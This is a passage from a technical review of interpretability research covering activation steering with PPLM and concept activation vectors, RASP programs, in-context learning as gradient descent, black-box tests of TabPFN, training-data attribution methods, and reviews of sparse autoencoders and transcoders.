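Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to ΔH, α is the step size and γ controls the normalization. To keep the text fluent, PPLM also penalizes departures from the original model's predictions and blends the edited and original probabilities. The attribute model can be a one-layer classifier or a word list. For a list, *p(a|H)* is the probability that the next token is one of its words.

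Dathathri and colleagues asked people whether the texts had the intended topic or sentiment. They also tried a version without steering, which generated several texts and kept the one the attribute model scored highest.

| Method | On topic | Right sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| Choosing the best of several texts | 15.8% | 41.5% |
| Steering | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Both | 51.7% | 73.7% |

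Steering clearly helped with topic. For sentiment, choosing among ordinary outputs did about as well as steering alone, without editing any activations.

The reproduction's results were less favorable. The team first used the original paper's opening, "The potato", with a military word list. With the published settings, only one of three texts contained a military word. After the team tuned the settings, all three did, but the military content had no real connection to potatoes. The team then tried 400 random settings on 31 combinations of opening and word list, and found that settings which made the text more fluent also made it more repetitive.

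An ordinary prompt often worked better than steering. Steering toward 50 machine-learning terms without a prompt didn't produce text about machine learning, but the prompt "The model is trained on the Iris dataset." did without any steering. The team judged these texts by eye from a few examples.

They also found that the word-list objective can favor one word over the others. With the list "sport, classify, representation, instance", most texts were about sport. The gradient of log(Σpᵢ) weights each word in proportion to its probability, so a word that is 100 times more likely than another gets 100 times the weight. They then gave each word its own weight *vᵢ*, changing the objective to log(Σvᵢpᵢ), which brought the texts closer to the technical words.

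The last experiment used PPLM to try to make text simpler by steering it toward common English words. Across 25 prompts, the share of words from the 1,000 most common rose from 61% to 79%, but readability hardly changed. The Flesch score improved slightly, from 69 to 70.8, while the Gunning-Fog index got worse, from 10.6 to 11.7. The post's page shows no comments, and a search found no public reviews, no reply from the researchers who developed PPLM and no later work that builds on the post.

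### Steering with a classifier's direction

*Steering LLMs' Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors* (Huang and Wang, 2025) extends earlier work on safety-related concepts to languages, styles and facts. A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear probe. In this study, the probes separate ordinary instructions from instructions with an added feature, such as being in French. Huang and Wang trained one probe per layer, mostly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 50 instructions of each kind for training and 50 for testing.

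*Steering LLMs Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors*, Huang's forum draft from September 2024, gives the update as *e ← e + g(θ, e, P₀)*, where *e* is a layer's activation and *θ* the probe's parameters. The function *g* shifts *e* until the probe's probability for "ordinary" falls to a chosen value *P₀*. For a logistic probe with weights *w* and offset *c*, the smallest such shift is

e ← e + [ln(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − (w·e + c)] · w/‖w‖²

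If the probe assigns a 99% probability to an instruction being ordinary, its log-odds are 4.6. Setting *P₀* to 10% requires log-odds of −2.2, so the edit moves the activation far enough along *w* to lower the log-odds by 6.8. The method skips layers where the probe does poorly on test data.

This steering worked well for the overall style of a text. The model included Python code in its answer to a question about making American coffee, and it answered English questions in French. Steering toward jokes and a fairy-tale style also worked. Steering toward Arabic was unstable, and the model sometimes answered in Indonesian, Spanish, Italian or Russian instead. The first few words of an answer were often the same as without steering.

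Editing failed for six other concepts, although the probes for them were also accurate. Huang and Wang could not reliably make the model play a character from the game *Genshin Impact*, call itself Kimi, hold to 9.11 < 9.8, forget the Bible, repeat every word or include a particular emoticon. They concluded that the technique is powerless for short factual knowledge. That may be true, but only two or three of the six concepts are about facts, and the base model was already inconsistent on comparisons like 9.11 and 9.8. The post shows sample answers but no success rates, which would matter here because *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that a related method's effect varies greatly between inputs and partly reflects spurious biases.

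A search found no public reviews of the post and no later work that uses it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar method in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* and reported good control of toxicity, sentiment, style and topic.

### Control without a location

Wang and Veitch found that edits worked on attention heads where probe accuracy was unremarkable, while Huang and Wang found accurate probes whose directions didn't steer the model's behavior. The two posts used different models and edits, but together they suggest that being able to read information from part of a model is separate from being able to control behavior by editing that part.

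This happens because training picks a probe's weights to separate two sets of examples, and whatever separates them best need not be what the model responds to. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde et al. (2025) address a version of this problem in image models and call it directional divergence. Huang's draft has an example in a language model. One French probe was trained on translated instructions and another on English instructions with a request for French. Both steered Llama toward French, but their directions were rather different, so there is little reason to treat either as the model's representation of French.

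When steering works, the later layers turn the added vector into the desired behavior. This control is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't show that the model produces anything like that vector when it behaves the same way without an edit.

The best evidence on that point comes from two behaviors that Huang and Wang's vectors could not produce: repeating every word and adding the emoticon. When the prompt asked for either one, steering in the opposite direction stopped the model from complying, but vectors trained on other concepts did not. So the edit had interfered with something the model was already using to follow the instruction.

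## Theory, toy models and literature reviews

Two of the track's earlier posts begin with a computation simple enough to write down, then relate it to what a transformer does. Experiments on a trained model, by contrast, can show that a component matters without showing what it computes.

### Programs a transformer could run

Finite state machines are a natural counterpart to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed a small programming language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), as a similar counterpart for transformers. Rush and Weiss (2023) rebuilt RASP in Python for a blog post with the same title as the paper.

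Every value in RASP is a sequence as long as the input. A program starts with the tokens and their positions, counted from 0, and can do arithmetic at each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do. It moves information between positions in two steps, selection and aggregation, which together imitate an attention head. Selection compares a "key" at each input position with a "query" at each output position and marks the pairs that match. For each output position, aggregation then adds up the values at the matching input positions.

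In Rush's own copy of *Thinking Like Transformers*, reversing "hello" takes two lines. The first finds the length of the word:

`length = (key(1) == query(1)).value(1)`

Since 1 always equals 1, every position selects all five positions, adds up five 1s and gets 5. The second line does the reversing:

`flip = (key(length - indices - 1) == query(indices)).value(tokens)`

Output position 0 needs an input position *i* with 5 − *i* − 1 = 0, so it selects position 4 and receives "o". Position 1 selects position 3 and receives "l", and so on until the output is "olleh". The program needs two attention layers because the second selection uses the length.

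The hardest exercise adds two numbers of any length in six layers, or five with care. For 683 + 345, the column sums are 9, 12 and 8. The 12 carries a 1 into the column on its left. That column sums to 9, so whether it passes on a carry depends on whether it receives one. The program marks such cases as undecided, then fills them all in at once by copying the nearest decided carry to the right. (Rush and Weiss's aggregation adds values, while the original RASP averages them, so the number of layers could double in a conversion.)

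A RASP program gives an upper limit on the layers and heads a task needs, but it doesn't show that a model trained on the task learned that program. RASP's selections are all or nothing, whereas real attention spreads its weight over many positions. A trained model may also have found a different method, or one that only works on numbers like those in its training data. Weiss and colleagues wrote only that a transformer "could conceivably" learn the tasks, though they also trained transformers to imitate RASP solutions. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained modified transformers that convert directly into readable programs, but these provide little evidence about ordinary models.

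The track's 2023 conflict rule allowed Weiss to work on both the paper and the post. This overlap probably did little harm, because the post is a tutorial and makes few claims that need an outside check. Teachers have used the post, and the slides for a practical session also called *Thinking Like Transformers* (2025) credit it for the addition exercise. The 96 Scopus citations in Bar-Ilan University's record of *Thinking Like Transformers* are for the original paper rather than the post.

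### In-context learning as gradient descent

In in-context learning, a model uses examples in its input to perform a task, with no change to its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) proposed that a transformer can do this by running a learning algorithm inside its layers. *Understanding in-context learning in transformers* (Rossi, Yuan and Hannagan, 2024) explained the argument and repeated the main experiments.

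The task is linear regression. A prompt contains *C* pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = w·xᵢ for some hidden vector *w*, followed by a new input x_q. The model has to predict the missing y. An ordinary learner would start from a guess for *w* and reduce the average squared error:

L(w) = (1/2C) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient of this loss is (1/C) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives w₁ = (η/C) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for the new input is

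w₁·x_q = (η/C) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q)

An attention head also takes the dot product of a query with the key at each position and uses the results to weight the values there. Ordinary attention first passes the dot products through a softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. Linear attention skips that step, so its output is Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q). This equals the formula above when the query is x_q, the keys are xᵢ and the values are (η/C)yᵢ.

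For example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and η = 0.4, one gradient step gives w₁ = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and a prediction of 6. Linear attention gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6. The answer is right because 0.4 happens to suit these inputs. If both pairs were (1, 2), the same η would give w₁ = 0.8 and a prediction of 2.4. A layer uses the same η for every prompt, so pretraining can only find a value that works fairly well across prompts.

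To test whether training produces such a layer, Rossi and colleagues trained a linear transformer with one head on random regression tasks and compared it with the hand-built version. Its loss, predictions and gradients converged to those of the hand-built layer, but only for a single value of η. They first found that value by search, then derived a formula for it. Stacking copies of the layer made both versions unstable, so they shrank each update, and with a factor of 0.7 the two matched again. They also tried LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. One-directional LSTMs never behaved like a gradient step, while bidirectional ones came closer with two or more layers but didn't fully match.

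Rossi and colleagues concluded that the trained and hand-built layers compute the same function, which seems right for this one-layer model. Calling that function gradient descent is partly a matter of taste, since the formula also describes a sum of the examples' labels, each weighted by the similarity between its input and the query.

Later theory supports the result but narrows its scope. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2024), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that a single linear-attention layer can do no better than one step of gradient descent on this kind of synthetic regression. But starting gradient descent from zero only makes sense if the hidden vectors average zero. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett showed in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* that if the vectors cluster around some other value, linear attention alone has an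 error that training can't remove. Adding a linear feed-forward layer fixes this by letting the model learn a better starting point. Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers Are Versatile In-Context Learners*, found that linear transformers can learn a more elaborate algorithm than plain gradient descent, with momentum and adjustments for noise.

Large language models are much further from this setting. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) notes that most of the synthetic studies, unlike language models, use restricted transformers, simplified regression tasks and direct training for in-context learning. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, objects that readers could easily take a claim about "optimized Transformers" to include GPT, although the experiments use small models on toy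 problems.

The formula also fits experiments on real language models poorly. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that the models use the labels in a prompt and can learn new tasks from them, but struggle to overcome preferences from pretraining and don't treat all the information in the prompt equally. In the one-step formula, *w* starts at zero, so there are no earlier preferences, and the order of the examples makes no difference. Some language models may still do something like gradient descent, but the regression result is poor evidence for it.

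### Testing a tabular model from the outside

TabPFN, a transformer that classifies table rows, is an in-context learner that people use on real data. Its developers pretrained it on artificial tables from randomly generated systems of causes and effects. Given a labeled table as context, it labels new rows without further training.

In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2024) studied TabPFN through its predictions, without examining its weights or activations. Once the labeled table is fixed, TabPFN is a function from a new row to a prediction, so McCarter chose small tables and plotted the function.

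McCarter gave TabPFN one red point at −1 and one green point at +1. The predicted probability of green wiggled slightly between the points instead of rising steadily from left to right, and the model was less certain far from them. Duplicating both points changed nothing, but duplicating only the red one made TabPFN more confident in green on the green side, which makes little sense. It also failed to pick up repeating patterns. In two dimensions, with one example per class, the plain model divided the plane nonsensically. Averaging 32 runs with shuffled columns and labels produced a map much like what you get by assigning each location to its nearest example.

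McCarter took this last result as a sign that TabPFN had learned nearest-neighbor classification for such cases. But with one example per class, any rule that gives closer examples more weight produces the same map, so the test can't distinguish a lookup of the single nearest point from a weighted vote over all of them.

The other tests checked whether TabPFN had merely overfitted to popular benchmarks. TabPFN was intended for tables with up to about 100 columns, but one dataset had 22,283 gene measurements for 57 tissue samples. On that dataset, it nearly matched logistic regression at predicting cancer status and beat two other standard methods. On images treated as rows of pixel values, it was competitive with few training examples but fell behind as their number grew. These results are decent evidence against pure benchmark overfitting, though they come from only three datasets. McCarter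 also noted that they apply to one saved checkpoint, not to the whole method.

In 2025 McCarter added tests of the second version. It did worse than the first on the simple plots, but it did well on a new parity test, which involves telling whether a row of bits has an odd number of 1s. Given 127 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit rows, it labeled held-out rows with over 99% accuracy. Changing any one bit flips the right answer, so a row's closest neighbors all have the opposite label, and the second version can't simply be looking up neighbors. Tests like these can rule out a mechanism, but many other mechanisms would still fit the predictions.

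Other researchers have since tried to explain individual predictions. In 2024 a group listed by MCML, a machine-learning center in Munich, adapted several methods to TabPFN, including Shapley values, a form of feature attribution. The only later use of McCarter's post found for this report is an entry in the TabPFN bibliography on the writer Gwern's website.

### Tracing outputs to training examples

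*Unraveling The Impact of Training Samples* (Chen, Zhang and Vinayak, 2024) reviewed three ways to estimate how much each training example affected a model. This is hard to observe directly in most models because the examples influence the output only through the weights. TabPFN, by contrast, takes its labeled examples as input, so a researcher can duplicate one and immediately see what changes.

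The influence of a training example on a test example is the change in the test loss after removing the training example and training again. Retraining once for every example costs far too much, so influence functions estimate the change from the finished model. With *n* training examples, removing *z* changes the loss on a test example *t* by about

(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where the gradients are with respect to the model's weights and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.

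In a made-up example, a model with one weight θ is trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 with the loss ½(θ − z)² and learns their average, 5. On a test value of 3, its loss is ½(5 − 3)² = 2. Without the 9, it would learn 3 and its test loss would be 0, so the true change is −2. In the formula, the test gradient is 2, the gradient for the 9 is −4 and *H* is 1, which gives 2 × (−4) / 3, or about −2.7. The estimate has the right sign but overstates the change, because the formula is an approximation for small changes and removing the 9 drops a third of the training data.

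The formula also assumes that training has reached the single best solution of a bowl-shaped loss. As *Unraveling The Impact of Training Samples* explains, the formula predicts the results of retraining well for logistic regression but poorly for an image network. The second method, datamodels, doesn't make this assumption. It trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. The predictions can be very accurate (a correlation above 0.99 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images), but that figure averages over 100 models for each subset. The third method, TRAK, avoids most of this computation. It approximates the network as linear around its trained weights, compresses the gradients with random projections and averages over fewer models.

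Chen, Zhang and Vinayak tested TRAK by training 90 small image networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For two randomly chosen test images, the top-scoring training images showed the same kind of object as the test image. This is a weak check, since any decent measure of image similarity would do the same. In a more demanding check, the scores had only a limited linear correlation with the models' actual outputs. The gradients also took up a lot of memory. The researchers still saw practical uses for TRAK, such as finding test images that have near copies in the training set.

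All three methods score examples one at a time, which is a problem when examples overlap. If a training set contains two copies of an image, removing one may have no effect even though removing both has a large one. Hu, Hu and colleagues found in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that influence functions often miss such collective effects.

### Two reviews and what came after

The track's two literature reviews on interpretability are both about what happens inside a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and Yeung, 2025) covers five techniques for models that take both images and text. *How To Open the Black Box* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on newer methods that split a language model's activations into simpler parts.

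These methods respond to a problem known as superposition. A network seems to represent more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The three main methods differ in what they try to reconstruct:

| Method | What it reconstructs | From what |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The activation at one point in the network | A few features from a large dictionary |
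| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF) | The neuron activations of one feed-forward layer over many inputs | Groups of neurons, in amounts of zero or more |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The outputs of the feed-forward layers | Features that read from one layer and can contribute to several |

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths fᵢ and rebuilds *h* as a sum Σ fᵢdᵢ, where each dᵢ is a fixed direction. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining feature corresponds to something recognizable.

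*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies SNMF to the activations inside feed-forward layers. These activations form a matrix *A*, with a column for each input, which SNMF approximates as *ZY*. Each column of *Z* is a feature, such as "neuron 5 up, neuron 9 down", and *Y* gives the amount of each feature in each input. The entries of *Y* can't be negative, so features can only be added together.

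*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains a transcoder, a wide, sparse layer that takes a feed-forward layer's input and imitates its output. The transcoder therefore approximates what the layer does, while a sparse autoencoder only describes what an activation contains. A cross-layer transcoder shares features between layers, which can shorten a long chain of near-identical features.

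On ICLR's track website, the abstract of Cao and colleagues' review describes the three methods as a "coherent, feature-centric framework" in which transcoders trace how "these features" change with depth. This makes the methods sound more unified than they are. Each learns its own features from a different target, so a sparse autoencoder's features need not match a transcoder's. The abstract in the conference program calls them only "complementary pathways". It also adds a fourth method, weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights at zero. OpenAI's team explained in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that these models have circuits simple enough to draw on a whiteboard, but take so much compute to train that developers will probably never use the method directly for frontier models.

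Neither abstract mentions a weakness in sparse autoencoders, and the only one Liu, Zhang and Yeung listed was the amount of computation they require. That now looks like the smaller problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several others: features that never activate, duplicate features, single concepts that split into many features, and dictionaries that change with the random seed. The last is especially awkward, because if two training runs on the same model give different features, at least some of the features are products of the run.

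Researchers also disagree about whether the features are useful for steering. *AxBench* reported that simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders, but a later paper replied that sparse autoencoders can outperform the baselines. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, SNMF steered three language models better than sparse autoencoders did. Even good steering would be limited evidence that a model uses the features, for the reasons Wang and Veitch gave.

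Like RASP programs, cross-layer transcoders can produce the right output by a different method from the model's. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied them to GPT-2's method for deciding whether one number is greater than another, which researchers had worked out earlier. The transcoders found relevant features, including unexpected ones for odd and even numbers, but the resulting account differed from the earlier one in several ways. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes cases where a concept had split into so many features that the direction the model used was missing.

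Liu, Zhang and Yeung noted that studies of vision-language models mostly cover single, fairly small models (2 to 7 billion parameters) and borrow tools built for text. They also noted that one group had concluded that LLaVA, an open vision-language model, summarizes an image in its last few visual tokens, but another group found little effect when it blocked attention to those tokens.

The review's claim that nobody had yet applied sparse autoencoders to vision-language models was doubtful even at the time, because the review cites work that applied them to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The claim was wrong if CLIP counts as a vision-language model, and elsewhere the review treats it as one.

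Later research has filled some of these gaps. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* compares LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 and finds that both model families locate an object mainly from the tokens that mark its extent, largely ignoring its internal structure. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026) introduces the first framework for tracing circuits in these models and tests the circuits by intervening on them.

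The review's worry about borrowed tools has held up better than its other concerns. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* extends it to models that also control robots. Many interpretability tools assume a single stream of activations and one output vocabulary. When a model lacks these, the tools still give plausible numbers, but the numbers don't mean what they would for a language model.
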